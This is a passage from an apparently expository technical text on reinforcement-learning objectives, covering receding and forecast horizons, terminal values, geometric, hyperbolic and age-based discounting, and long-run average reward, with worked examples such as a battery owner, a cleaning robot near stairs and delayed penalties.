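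A fixed lifetime meets this condition, because every step before the deadline has weight 1 and every step after it has weight 0, no matter when the agent assigns the weights. A receding horizon does not meet it. Suppose an agent at step 0 looks six steps ahead, counting steps 0 to 5. It gives weight 1 to a reward of 100 at step 5 and weight 0 to a reward of 110 at step 6, so it plans to take the 100. One step later both rewards have weight 1, and it prefers to wait for the 110. This agent becomes more patient as the rewards come nearer, unlike the people in the dollar example, who become less patient. Lattimore and Hutter also use their theorem to derive a discrete version of a result that the economist Robert Strotz published in 1955. If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, the agent is time consistent only if the weights shrink by the same factor at each step, as they do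 in the discounted sum.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, treat time inconsistency as a planning error in which the agent wrongly predicts what it will do later. An agent that predicts itself correctly can do better, even with a two-step horizon. Suppose Hutter's agent knows that it will collect at any even-numbered step it reaches and wait at any odd-numbered one. At step 1 it waits, because it expects to collect 1/2 at step 2. At step 2 it knows that if it waits, it will wait again at step 3, the last step it can see, so it collects the 1/2 as predicted. Lattimore and Hutter show that such a self-predicting policy exists in general.

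Game-playing programs commonly use a receding horizon, searching a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely makes them seriously inconsistent, presumably because few games keep offering a slightly larger prize for waiting. Dropping a plan can even be useful. With a receding horizon of four weekends, a healthy Sam always plans to relax now and party on later healthy weekends, but relaxes again when they come. The plan included those parties only because it stopped after four weekends. Sam ends up healthy ten weekends in eleven, compared with five in eight for a horizon of three.

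A designer who fixes the agent's lifetime must know it beforehand, and guessing a very large one isn't always safe. Hutter regards any particular choice of horizon as arbitrary and considers what happens as the lifetime m grows without limit. The best time to collect the reward is always step m, so the agent waits longer as m grows. In the limit it waits for ever, even though it could have had a reward as close to 1 as its designer liked.

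### When later data cannot change the first decision

In many problems an agent can safely ignore the distant future. Suppose a battery starts empty, holds one unit of electricity, can fill or empty completely in an hour, and loses no energy. Its owner can buy or sell electricity at 10 per unit this hour and 50 the next. The owner should charge the battery now, whatever prices come later. If later prices make it better to end the second hour with an empty battery, the owner can sell the unit during that hour for a profit of 40. If they make it better to end with a full one, the owner will have paid 10 for the unit instead of 50.

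The owner can't tell what to do in the second hour from the two known prices alone, since the third price might be 500. But if the third price is known to be 20, the owner should sell at 50, because buying back at 20 leaves a full battery and a profit of 30.

In operations research, the *decision horizon* is the stretch of time for which the planner commits to decisions. The *forecast horizon* is a stretch long enough that data beyond it cannot make those decisions wrong. In the battery example, a forecast horizon of two hours is long enough to decide the first hour, and one of three hours is long enough to decide the first two. *How long is long enough?* (2024) uses these definitions for scheduling energy storage. It calls the shortest sufficient forecast horizon the *minimum forecast horizon*, and any longer one is also sufficient.

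Whether the data are enough depends on what the planner assumes about later data. The battery's owner has a "strong" horizon, which requires no assumption about later prices. Sam has a "weak" horizon, which holds only if later data meet some condition. Suppose Sam's table is certain to hold for four weekends, and after that Sam knows only that being healthy will be worth at least as much as being sick. A healthy Sam should then relax now, however much health turns out to be worth. Three weekends of data would not be enough, because Sam should party now if health is worth nothing extra afterwards, but relax if it is worth 5 extra. Bès and Sethi (1988), in *Concepts of Forecast and Decision Horizons*, use a conditional definition that covers both strong and weak horizons, and develop ways to compute the horizon in problems that involve chance and discounting.

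Bean and Smith (1984), in *Conditions for the Existence of Planning Horizons*, prove that such a date exists in a broad class of problems. They consider an endless series of decisions, each with a finite set of options, where costs are discounted and eventually stay below some exponential function. An optimal endless strategy then exists, and at least one finite version of the problem has the same first decision as an optimal endless strategy. If the optimal strategy also settles into a repeating cycle, it is the only optimal one for almost every interest rate, and a planning horizon exists.

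Discounting limits how much distant rewards can be worth. If every reward lies between 0 and R, all rewards from step T onwards add up to at most γᵀR / (1 − γ). Once the best first action leads every alternative by more than that, no later data can change the choice. In the three-path example with γ = 0.9, the 10-path leads the 11-path by only 0.59. Suppose the agent knows the rewards of the first T steps, but knows only that later ones lie between 0 and 11. In the worst case, the 10-path's later rewards are all 0 and the 11-path's continue as before, which reduces the 10-path's lead by 100 × 0.9ᵀ. This reduction is 0.64 for T = 48 and 0.57 for T = 49, so the agent needs 49 steps of data. With γ = 1, no number of steps would be enough, since later rewards could reverse any lead.

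A designer might instead lengthen the horizon until the first decision stops changing. *Discovery of Optimal Solution Horizons in Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* describes a search through a series of truncated problems, but agreement between several truncations is weak evidence by itself that the decision has settled. In the three-path example with plain sums, the 10-path is best at every horizon from 6 to 15, so a designer who stopped after those ten matching answers would have missed the change at 17.

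Sometimes no forecast horizon exists. Let γ = 1/2, and let an agent choose once between two streams of rewards:

A: 1, 0, 3, 0, 3, 0, …

B: 0, 3, 0, 3, 0, 3, …

Both streams have a discounted sum of exactly 2. Over one step A leads by 1 to 0, over two steps B leads by 1.5 to 1, over three A leads by 1.75 to 1.5, and the lead keeps alternating forever. If the streams continue as shown, either choice is optimal. But a change in a single reward, however small and however late, would make one of them strictly better, so the agent can't be sure which to choose by looking any finite number of steps ahead. *Solution and Forecast Horizons for Infinite-Horizon Nonhomogeneous Markov Decision Processes* concerns problems like this, with several optimal first decisions, and notes that some cannot be solved with any finite amount of data.

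The example also shows why Bean and Smith's result holds for "almost every" interest rate. The two streams tie only at γ = 1/2. With γ = 0.49, A is better by about 0.013, and if later rewards lie between 0 and 3, nine steps of data are enough to choose A.

A near-tie matters less if the designer will accept a small loss. *Rolling Horizon Policies in Multistage Stochastic Programming* (2021) calls a horizon ε-sufficient if planning that far ahead, or any further, loses at most ε compared with planning with no cut-off. In a Markov decision process with rewards between 0 and R, a receding-horizon agent that plans h steps ahead and discounts the rewards within them is guaranteed a discounted total within γʰR / (1 − γ) of the best possible. With γ = 0.9 and R = 11, a horizon of 45 steps keeps the loss below 1.

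The guarantee holds because each new plan is worth at least as much as the rest of the old one, and a reward postponed forever is worth nothing after discounting. The agent therefore earns at least the value of its first plan. Without discounting, the guarantee fails, as it did for Hutter's agent. With γ = 0.9 and the same two-step horizon, that agent waits until step 4 and then collects the reward, because 0.75 now is better than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 at the next step.

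### Giving the last state a value

A plan that stops after h steps treats every state it could end in as equally good. This is why Sam parties on the last weekend, and why a machine with a short horizon can become reckless, since damage after the cut-off costs it nothing. The usual repair is to add a *terminal value*, an estimate U of what the state at the end of the plan is worth for the future:

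rₖ + rₖ₊₁ + … + rₖ₊ₕ₋₁ + U(sₖ₊ₕ).

Hutter notes that chess programs cut the search off after some number of moves and add a heuristic reward at the last move, so a position with a strong attack scores better than one that is about to collapse.

A good terminal value can replace many steps of planning. Without one, a healthy Sam chooses to relax only when planning at least four weekends ahead. If ending healthy is valued at 6 more than ending sick, three weekends are enough. A difference of 11 reduces this to two, and the long-run difference of 12.73 reduces it to one. The estimate doesn't have to be exact, because any difference above 12 leads Sam to the right choice when planning one weekend ahead.

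The condition a planner places on the final state can also determine whether a forecast horizon exists. *Further Results on Planning Horizons in the Production Smoothing Problem* studies a factory that has to meet changing demand, where a horizon can arise at a bottleneck, a time when the warehouse is empty or full. A bottleneck can make earlier decisions independent of later demand, because the stock at that moment is the same whatever comes later. Whether a given kind of bottleneck does this depends on the condition on the final stock.

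Adding a terminal value does not always stop an agent from dropping its plans. Hutter's agent with the two-step horizon would still wait for ever if its designer added a value for not having collected yet, because delay carries no penalty and, at every step, waiting once and then collecting already beats collecting now.

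## Discounting future reward

The discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … with γ below 1, includes every future reward. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 after one step, 3.5 after ten steps and 0.0003 after a hundred. The weights shrink by the same factor at each step, so an agent that maximises this sum is time consistent, unlike many agents with a receding horizon.

### Finite totals and easy computation

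If no reward is larger than R, the discounted sum is at most

R + γR + γ²R + … = R / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, an endless stream of 1s is worth 10 and an endless stream of 2s is worth 20, so the agent can rank them even though both undiscounted totals are infinite. The office robot's short mail run, worth 16 without discounting, is worth 12.8 with γ = 0.9. If the robot then runs forever and never gets more than 10 per step, the rest adds at most 0.9⁶ × 10 / 0.1 = 53.1, so no continuation brings the total above 66. (The example comes from Boutilier and colleagues, who get 12.2 for the mail run because they also subtract 1 in the last state.) The discounted sum can still be infinite if the rewards have no limit. For example, if they grow by 20% per step, each discounted term is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times the one before.

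Discounting also makes the best policy easier to compute. Bellman's equation has the unknown values V on both sides, so a program can start with any guess, put it into the right-hand side, and use the result as its next guess. Repeating this is called *value iteration*. For Sam with γ = 0.8, starting from zero, the next three guesses for the healthy state are 10, 16.1 and 20.2, and later guesses converge to the true value of 35.7. The larger of the two states' errors falls from 35.7 to 25.7, 19.6 and 15.6.

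Each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less. Suppose two guesses differ by at most e in any state. Then, for each action, the expected value of the next state differs by at most e, or by at most γe after discounting. Choosing the best action can't widen that gap. A rule with this property is a *contraction*, which guarantees that the guesses converge and that Bellman's equation has only one solution. If there were two, applying the rule would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together, which is impossible. Without discounting, this guarantee no longer holds, and Sam's totals keep rising forever as the number of weekends grows.

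A discount factor close to 1 makes this slower. To be sure of reducing the error a thousandfold, a program needs 66 rounds with γ = 0.9, 688 with 0.99 and 6,905 with 0.999.

Discounting also simplifies the optimal policy. With a fixed lifetime, the best action can depend on how many steps remain, because each round of backward induction produces a new set of values. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, point out that in the discounted version the same value function appears on both sides of the Bellman equation. The agent therefore faces the same problem whenever it returns to a state, so it can follow a stationary policy, taking the same action there each time. Hardt and Recht call discounting a mathematical convenience, which is a fair description of the benefits so far, since none of them is a reason to think that later rewards matter less.

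### Interest, the chance of stopping, and convenience

Kaelbling and colleagues list three ways to interpret γ: as an interest rate, as the probability of living another step, or as a trick to keep the sum finite.

One argument for discounting comes from interest. If money earns interest at rate i per step, 1 unit received t steps from now is worth 1/(1 + i)ᵗ today. This is γᵗ with γ = 1/(1 + i), so i = (1 − γ)/γ, and a discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to interest of about 5.3% per step. The argument suits a trading program that can reinvest its profits, and it doesn't require the program ever to stop. But it works only if the agent or its owner can invest the reward, a condition that Boutilier and colleagues state explicitly, so it doesn't apply to a reward such as a minute of comfort in a warm room.

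Even where the argument from interest applies, the interest rate determines the discount factor. At 5% a year, an agent that acts once a second should use γ = 0.9999999985. Interest can't justify γ = 0.99 for that agent, because a reward would then lose half its value with every 69 seconds of delay.

The *stopping-chance* argument is more precise. Suppose that after every step the machine keeps running with probability γ and stops for good with probability 1 − γ, whatever the agent does. The agent receives the reward rₜ only if the machine has survived t of these draws, which has probability γᵗ. Step t therefore contributes γᵗ times the expected reward at that step, and the expected total over the machine's lifetime is

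E(r₀) + γE(r₁) + γ²E(r₂) + ….

This is the expected discounted sum, so an agent that maximises its plain total over such a lifetime ranks policies exactly as an immortal agent with discount factor γ does. If every step gives a reward of 1, the total equals the number of steps, so the average lifetime is 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ = 0.8, Sam's value of 35.7 is the total that a healthy Sam can expect if each weekend has a one in five chance of being the last.

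The derivation assumes a constant chance of stopping. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, warn that a single γ may misrepresent cases where termination depends on the state or the action. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 10 per step next to a staircase, where it has a 2% chance per step of a fatal fall, and 9 per step elsewhere, where the chance is 0.1%. If the designer covers both risks with γ = 0.99, staying by the staircase is worth 1,000 and staying elsewhere is worth 900, so the robot works by the stairs. If the designer instead puts the true risks in the transition probabilities, where risks that the agent can influence belong, the staircase is worth 10/0.02 = 500 and the rest of the house 9/0.001 = 9,000, so the robot works away from the stairs.

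The stopping-chance argument doesn't fit an agent that never stops, either. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, point out that a continuing task doesn't imply any probability of termination. If the lifetime is infinite, the chance of stopping is zero and γ should be 1. A designer can use the argument if the infinite lifetime is only a model of a machine that will one day fail, but then the machine's expected lifetime determines γ. For a robot that acts once a second and lasts ten years on average, 1 − γ is about three in a billion.

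The remaining justification is convenience. Any agent's designer can appeal to it, but it gives no reason to prefer one discount factor γ to another. This is a problem whenever the choice of γ changes the agent's behaviour. For example, a healthy Sam switches from partying to relaxing at γ = 30/31, or about 0.968. Dewanto and Gallagher call a discount factor "artificial" if it is part of the solution method rather than the problem. Boutilier and colleagues advise designers to verify that discounting is appropriate.

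The interest argument applies to an agent with an infinite lifetime if its rewards can earn more reward, but the stopping-chance argument doesn't apply. The agent's designer can discount for convenience after checking that the choice of γ doesn't decide the outcome. A designer might also simply prefer good things to come sooner, a preference for which the economist Tjalling Koopmans provided axioms.

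### How far ahead the agent looks

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), the same total as 1/(1 − γ) steps with weight 1. People therefore call this number the *effective horizon*. Hutter instead defines the effective horizon as the number of steps it takes for the weights to add up to half the total.

| γ | 1/(1 − γ) | Steps that hold half the weight | Steps that hold 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
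| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 |

In all three rows, more than a third of the total weight lies beyond the effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, so a large enough reward past that point can still determine what the agent does.

An agent will still do badly at a task that requires planning further ahead than γ allows. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that plans only for reward with one that also values information. In two tasks that required several observations before the agents could act well, the information-seeking agent had no advantage at γ = 0.9 or 0.95. At 0.99, its success rate was 7 percentage points higher in one task and 22 points higher in the other. In a third task, which had a single observation action, both agents succeeded at least 99% of the time at every discount factor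 tested.

Since γ applies per step, it means nothing until someone says how long a step is. Suppose a thermostat acts once a minute with γ = 0.99, and an engineer speeds it up to once a second. A reward one hour away used to have weight 0.99⁶⁰ = 0.55. If the engineer leaves γ alone, the weight becomes 0.99³⁶⁰⁰, which is about 0.0000000000000002. To keep it at 0.55, sixty of the new steps must discount as much as one old step did. The general rule is

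new γ = (old γ)^(new step length / old step length),

which here gives 0.99^(1/60) = 0.99983. The effective horizon is then about 6,000 seconds, or 100 minutes, as before. The engineer must also adjust any reward that accumulates over time, so that 60 per minute becomes 1 per second, while a one-off reward keeps its size. Otherwise the agent's comfort will suddenly count sixty times as much as, say, the penalty for tripping a fuse.

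In the three-path example, the discounted values all have the denominator 1 − γ, so only the numerators 2γ², 10γ⁵ and 11γ⁶ matter. The 2-path and the 10-path tie when 2γ² = 10γ⁵, which gives γ³ = 1/5 and γ ≈ 0.585. The 10-path and the 11-path tie when 10γ⁵ = 11γ⁶, which gives γ = 10/11 ≈ 0.909. The agent takes the 2-path when γ is below about 0.585, the 10-path when γ is between about 0.585 and 0.909, and the 11-path when γ is higher.

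The 11-path gives 10% more reward per step than the 10-path in return for one extra step of waiting. The upper threshold, γ = 10/11, is therefore equivalent to an interest rate of exactly 10%, and an agent with a lower rate chooses the 11-path. The common choice of γ = 0.9 corresponds to 11.1%, slightly more than 10%, so the agent takes the smaller reward forever.

### Harm that comes late

The same arithmetic applies to penalties, with worse consequences. Meinert and colleagues consider an agent that can take a benefit B now, at the price of an unavoidable penalty C after d steps. The alternative is safe and worth nothing. A discounting agent takes the benefit whenever

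B > γᵈC.

Suppose the benefit B is 1, the penalty C is 100 and the discount factor γ is 0.95. If the penalty arrives after 89 steps, it counts as 1.04, so the agent declines. If it arrives after 90 steps, it counts as 0.99, and the agent accepts a harm a hundred times as large as the benefit.

Making the penalty larger helps little. The agent accepts a penalty of 10,000 if it is delayed by 180 steps, and a penalty of a million if it is delayed by 270, so each hundredfold increase adds only 90 steps to the delay required. Raising γ helps more. The delay required for a penalty of 100 is 459 steps when γ is 0.99 and 4,603 when it is 0.999. But for any γ below 1, the agent will still accept the penalty if the delay is long enough.

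The penalty counts for more as it gets closer. Ten steps before the harm arrives, it counts as 60, and the agent would give up almost that much reward to prevent it. The agent is still time-consistent, because it knew from the start that the penalty would weigh more later, and it hasn't dropped any plan. But if its first decision was irreversible, the added weight can't change the outcome.

Uncertainty about the delay makes the agent more careful. If the delay is a random number D, the penalty counts as C times the expected value of γᴰ. Suppose a penalty of 100 is certain to come, but the delay is equally likely to be 10 or 190 steps. The penalty counts as 29.9, nearly all of it from the early case. If the delay is instead fixed at 100 steps, which is the same average, the penalty counts as only 0.6. The agent would therefore refuse a benefit of 1 that brings the penalty after the uncertain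 delay, but accept it if the delay is fixed.

The chance of stopping excuses the agent only for discounting harms that end with it, such as wear on its own motor. If γ = 0.95 really is the probability that the machine survives each step, there is only a 1% chance that it will still be running after 90 steps, so motor wear that far ahead matters little. But if it has damaged a dam, the people downstream will suffer the flood whether or not the machine is still running.

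A designer could try to deter the agent with a large penalty, but the size needed depends on the delay. To outweigh a benefit of 1 with γ = 0.95, the penalty must exceed 101 for a delay of 90 steps and about 28,500 for a delay of 200. Meinert and colleagues recommend an explicit safety or risk constraint for outcomes that should be avoided whatever their timing. The designer must word this constraint carefully for an agent that never stops, because any constant risk makes the harm certain in the end, as with the two reactor controllers. A limit on the risk per step or per year is therefore often the right choice.

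### Weights that shrink at a changing rate

Studies of human choice often use *hyperbolic discounting* instead of geometric weights. It gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + κt), where κ is a positive constant. With κ = 1 the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, falling quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

Hyperbolic weights reproduce the change of mind about $100 and $110. With κ = 1 per day, $100 in 30 days counts as 100/31 = 3.23 and $110 in 31 days as 110/32 = 3.44, so the person plans to wait. Thirty days later, the $100 counts as 100 and the $110 as 55, so the person takes the $100. An agent that applies these weights afresh at each step is therefore not time consistent. Hyperbolic weights also don't keep the total value finite, which is why the designer of an endless agent wanted discounting. A steady reward of 1 is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which is infinite,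 as it is without discounting.

Hyperbolic weights can, however, follow from reasonable assumptions about survival. Suppose the machine survives each step with some constant probability γ, and its designer considers every value of γ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance of surviving t steps is the average of γᵗ over all those values, which is 1/(t + 1). If the agent treats its survival so far as evidence that γ is high, then at step k it gives a reward t steps away the weight (k + 1)/(k + t + 1). These are the weights it gave the same rewards at the start, all multiplied by k + 1, so the agent is time consistent. It becomes inconsistent only if it ignores how long it has lasted and uses 1/(t + 1) afresh at every step.

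In Hutter's general discounting, a step's weight depends on its number, counted from the start of the agent's life, not on its distance from the present. The relative weights of any two steps therefore never change, so the agent is time consistent whatever the weights are. Hutter also requires the weights to have a finite sum, which rules out 1/(t + 1) but allows 1/(k(k + 1)) for step k, counting from 1. With these last weights, the total from step k onwards is 1/k and the total from step 2k onwards is 1/(2k). At step k, half of the remaining weight therefore lies in the next k steps, so the agent's effective horizon equals its age.

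| Weight | Steps that hold half the remaining weight | Finite sum for bounded rewards? | Time consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| γᵗ, for t steps from now | constant | yes | yes |
| 1/(1 + κt), for t steps from now | none, as the total is infinite | no | no |
| 1/(k(k + 1)), for step number k | k | yes | yes |
| 1/k^(1+ε) with ε > 0, for step number k | about (2^(1/ε) − 1)k | yes | yes |
| 1/(k ln² k), for step number k above 1 | about k² | yes | yes |

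Suppose the weights are 1/(k(k + 1)) and the agent is offered the three paths at different ages. At step k, the 10-path is worth 10k/(k + 5) and the 11-path is worth 11k/(k + 6). The agent prefers the 10-path up to step 4, is indifferent between the two at step 5, and prefers the 11-path from step 6. It becomes more patient without ever breaking a plan, because at step 1 it already knows that it would choose the 11-path at step 20. Hutter remarks that people seem to behave similarly, since they seldom plan more than about as many years ahead as they have lived.

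With an effective horizon equal to the agent's age, the designer doesn't have to choose a time scale, because the horizon is the same whether time is measured in seconds or hours. A growing horizon also helps with learning. Hutter notes that with any fixed γ below 1, an agent that learns about gambling machines optimally can still get stuck with a worse one. In the earlier example, an agent with γ = 0.9 tries the new machine, but if the first play loses, it returns to the familiar one permanently, despite a 16% chance that the new one is better. If the agent's effective horizon keeps growing, another try eventually becomes worthwhile. Hutter reports that an agent using the weights 1/(k(k + 1)) does as well on such problems in the long run as one that knew the probabilities from the start.

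Discounting this way makes the agent more complicated. Its best action depends on its age as well as its state, so it needs a clock and may have no optimal stationary policy. Dewanto and Gallagher leave such schemes out of their comparison because the schemes lack the mathematical advantages of geometric weights. The agent is also very short-sighted when young. At step 1, half of all the weight lies on the immediate reward, which is dangerous if an early mistake is permanent. A designer can avoid this by starting the clock at 1,000 instead of 1, but that still amounts to choosing a time scale.

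### One discount factor for the goal, another for the solver

A designer can use one discount factor to define the agent's objective and a lower one to search for a policy. The lower factor is a tool for the search and does not imply that the future matters less.

Discounting can help when the agent's model of the world is inaccurate, because it limits how much a small error in the model builds up over many steps. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step and has a 1% chance per step of breaking down for good, but the agent estimates that chance at 0.5% from limited data. With γ = 0.99, the machine's true value is 50.3 and the agent's estimate is 66.9, which is 33% too high. With γ = 0.9, the true value is 9.17 and the estimate is 9.57, which is 4% too high.

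Jiang and colleagues studied this trade-off in 2015, and *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports their results. They proved a limit on how much an agent can lose by planning in an estimated model with a reduced discount factor. The limit depends on the amount of data and on how many policies could be optimal for at least one choice of transition probabilities, given the rewards and the discount factor. Lowering the discount factor reduces the number of such policies, so the planner has fewer chances to pick one that only looks good because of errors in the model. In their experiments, intermediate discount factors did best, and the best value rose as the model became more accurate. *POMRL* (2022) describes the same pattern and adds that accurate prior knowledge of the transition probabilities also raises the best discount factor.

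A lower factor can also speed up learning. Dewanto and Gallagher trained agents on a small grid using Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience. The real goal was the highest long-run average reward. Discount factors below about 0.83 led to worse policies, while factors far above it slowed learning. This threshold is hard to calculate even when the designer knows every probability and reward, and it changes with the size of the grid and the rewards.

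How much could the lower factor cost? Dewanto and Gallagher quote a bound from Petrik and Scherrer. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal values under the two discount factors differ by at most

(γ_goal − γ_solver) R / ((1 − γ_goal)(1 − γ_solver)).

With a discount factor of 0.99 in the goal and 0.95 in the solver, and R = 1, the bound is 80, out of a maximum possible value of 100. But an agent that earns 1 at every step whatever it does reaches the bound exactly, because its reward stream is worth 100 under the goal's factor and 20 under the solver's, even though its behaviour has lost nothing. The bound is therefore too loose for a designer to learn much from it about a particular machine.

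It is more informative to score the solver's policy with the goal's discount factor. If Sam's goal uses 0.99 and the solver uses 0.95, the solver's policy is to party when healthy. Scored at 0.99, that policy is worth 630 to a healthy Sam, compared with 638 for always relaxing, so the shortcut loses about 1% of the value. The loss is much larger with the delayed penalty of 100. If the goal uses 0.999, the penalty still counts as 91 after 90 steps, far more than the benefit of 1, but an agent whose solver uses 0.95 will take the benefit anyway.

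## Maximising the long-run average

For a policy π that starts in state s, the long-run average, or gain, is

g(π, s) = lim E[r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁] / n as n → ∞.

If the agent follows a stationary policy, the long-run average simplifies to Σ d(s) r(s), where d(s) is the fraction of its steps that the agent spends in state s in the long run, and r(s) is the reward the policy earns there.

For example, suppose Sam always relaxes and is healthy on a fraction d of weekends. That fraction has to stay the same from one weekend to the next, so d = 0.95d + 0.5(1 − d), which gives d = 10/11. Relaxing earns 7 when Sam is healthy and 0 when Sam is sick, so the average is 70/11, or 6.36. The same calculation covers Sam's other policies:

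| Policy | Share of weekends healthy | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| always relax | 10/11 | **6.36** |
| party when healthy, relax when sick | 5/8 | 6.25 |
| relax when healthy, party when sick | 2/3 | 5.33 |
| always party | 1/4 | 4.00 |

So Sam should always relax, which the discounted sum recommends only for γ above 30/31. The designer didn't have to choose a horizon or a discount factor to get this answer. The length of a step doesn't affect the ranking of policies either. If a thermostat acts sixty times as often, and the engineer rescales the rewards that accumulate over time, every policy's average reward per step falls to a sixtieth, so the ranking stays the same.

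The average also works for the rooms where the final-state rule failed. The room alternating between 1 and 0 averages 0.5, the one alternating between 10 and 9 averages 9.5, and the one that is comfortable for 999 of every 1,000 steps averages 0.999.

### Running averages that never settle

The limit in the definition doesn't always exist. Hutter gives a sequence of rewards that starts with a single 1, followed by two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, sixteen 1s and so on. The running average goes like this:

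| Steps so far | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 | 127 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average so far | 1 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Each block of equal rewards is one step longer than all the earlier blocks combined, so it is always long enough to pull the average back, and the average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and about 2/3.

A designer who wants a single number can take the *lower limit*, which is the lowest value that the running average keeps coming back to, however long the run. The *upper limit* is the highest such value. For Hutter's sequence, the lower limit is 1/3 and the upper limit is 2/3. The cautious version of the criterion ranks policies by the lower limit, and the optimistic version ranks them by the upper limit. A cautious agent would therefore choose a steady 0.5 per step over Hutter's sequence, while an optimistic agent would choose the sequence.

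The cautious version makes more sense for a machine that somebody will switch off at an unknown time, because that could happen at the end of a long bad stretch. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues, 2019) also uses this version in its definition. But the cautious version doesn't depend on how good the good stretches are, so Hutter's sequence scores no better than a steady 1/3.

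Many designers will never face this problem. Dewanto, Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning*, note that the limit exists for every stationary policy in a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. To produce Hutter's sequence in such a process, an agent would have to count steps through ever longer blocks, which a stationary policy can't do. The problem can arise when the agent's behaviour depends on its whole history, as a learning agent's does, or when the world keeps changing.

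Hutter also compares the running average with the discounted value of future rewards, measured from later and later steps and rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. If both settle, they settle on the same number, whatever the weights, but either can settle without the other. For the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, … the average settles at 0.5, while the discounted value with γ = 0.9 keeps alternating between 0.526 and 0.474. For the doubling blocks, the average never settles, but the discounted value with weights 1/(k ln² k) does.

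### Starting states and permanent mistakes

Sam's long-run average is the same whether Sam starts healthy or sick, because each state leads to the other sooner or later. In some worlds, though, the average depends on the starting state. Suppose a robot earns 5 per step upstairs and 2 per step downstairs, and it can't climb stairs. If it stays where it starts, its average is 5 or 2, depending on the floor. If it starts on a landing and has a 70% chance of ending up upstairs, its expected average is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1, although any single run will average either 5 or 2.

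Researchers classify worlds by how much the average can depend on the starting state. In a *unichain* world, every stationary policy ends up circulating within one group of states, the same group wherever it starts, so each policy has a single average. The condition for a *weakly communicating* world is weaker. Apart from some states that the agent eventually leaves for good whatever it does, every state must be reachable from every other under some policy. If the robot could climb stairs, "stay on your floor" would still average 5 or 2, depending on the floor, but the best achievable average would be 5 from everywhere.

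An agent that has to learn how its world works may get stuck after a mistake it can't undo, whereas one that already knows the world can plan to avoid the mistake. Suppose an agent must choose between two unmarked doors that lock behind it. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step for ever, and the other to a room that gives no reward. An agent that picks the left door does perfectly if the reward is there, but otherwise misses out on 1 per step for ever, and no learning method can do well in both cases. For this reason, Wei and colleagues treat a weakly communicating world as the minimum condition for a learner's average reward to approach the best possible. Hutter objects that the real world doesn't meet conditions of this kind, since an agent that loses an arm won't get it back.

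Permanent breakdown causes a different problem, even for an agent that knows all the probabilities. The cleaning robot that risks a fatal fall can expect to earn 500 over its lifetime if it works near the stairs and 9,000 if it works elsewhere. But it is certain to fall eventually and earn nothing afterwards, so its long-run average is 0 in both places. The average is the same whether a machine lasts fifty steps or a thousand. For a machine like this, the designer should use the total reward before breakdown, which is finite.

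If the risk near the stairs were exactly zero, the robot would earn 10 per step there for ever, and its average would be 10. With a risk of one in a billion, its average is 0. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) warn in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that a tiny change in a policy can change its average drastically, as it does here. Learning methods that improve a policy by small adjustments can therefore do badly. Assuming that the world is unichain rules out some of these jumps, but Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that checking this assumption is NP-hard even when every probability is known, which means that no known method is fast on all large problems.

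### Gains and losses that vanish

Suppose one agent takes the 11-path at once, and another does nothing for a million steps and then earns 11 per step. After n steps, the second agent's average is

11 × (n − 1,000,000) / n.

The idle agent's average reward is 5.5 after two million steps and 10.89 after a hundred million, and its limit is 11. The agent is therefore optimal under this criterion, even though, at one step per second, it wastes eleven and a half days and needs more than three years to bring its average within 1% of 11.

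An agent can earn nothing at infinitely many steps without lowering its long-run average. If it earns nothing at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and every later square number, and 11 at all other steps, its total loss grows without limit. But it earns nothing at only 1,000 of its first million steps, so its average over those steps is 10.989, and the average still approaches 11 as the agent continues.

For the same reason, the average doesn't help an agent decide when, or whether, to collect a reward that it can collect only once. Hutter's agent, which could collect (k − 1)/k at any step k, averages 0 whether it collects early, late or never.

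The long-run average fully reflects repeated harm, however late it comes, but a single catastrophe affects it only if rewards stay lower for ever after. For example, an agent with γ = 0.95 accepts a deal that gives it 1 now and a penalty of 100 after 90 steps. If the deal comes up once every hundred steps, accepting it each time lowers the long-run average by 99/100 per step, however long the penalty is delayed, so an agent that maximises the average will refuse. If the deal comes up only once, accepting it doesn't change the average, and this would be true even if the penalty were a billion.

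Dewanto and Gallagher point out that the long-run average works especially badly for tasks that end. The agent earns nothing more after it reaches the stopping state, so every policy averages 0. The agent that reaches its goal in four steps, for a total of 6, ties with the one that takes seven steps and gets 3. Separating these policies requires a tie-breaker such as bias. The average is safe to use alone in a *recurrent* world, where every stationary policy keeps returning to every state, because the agent then never leaves an early phase behind for good.

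### An identity that links averaging and discounting

A short calculation connects the average with the discounted sum. Let v(s) be the discounted value of some stationary policy from state s, and suppose its long-run average g doesn't depend on the starting state. Choose the starting state at random, giving each state s the probability d(s), the fraction of time that the policy spends there in the long run. One step later, the probabilities are still the same, because these are exactly the fractions that the policy leaves unchanged. The expected reward is therefore Σ d(s) r(s) = g at the first step, the second step and every later one. Discounting these rewards gives

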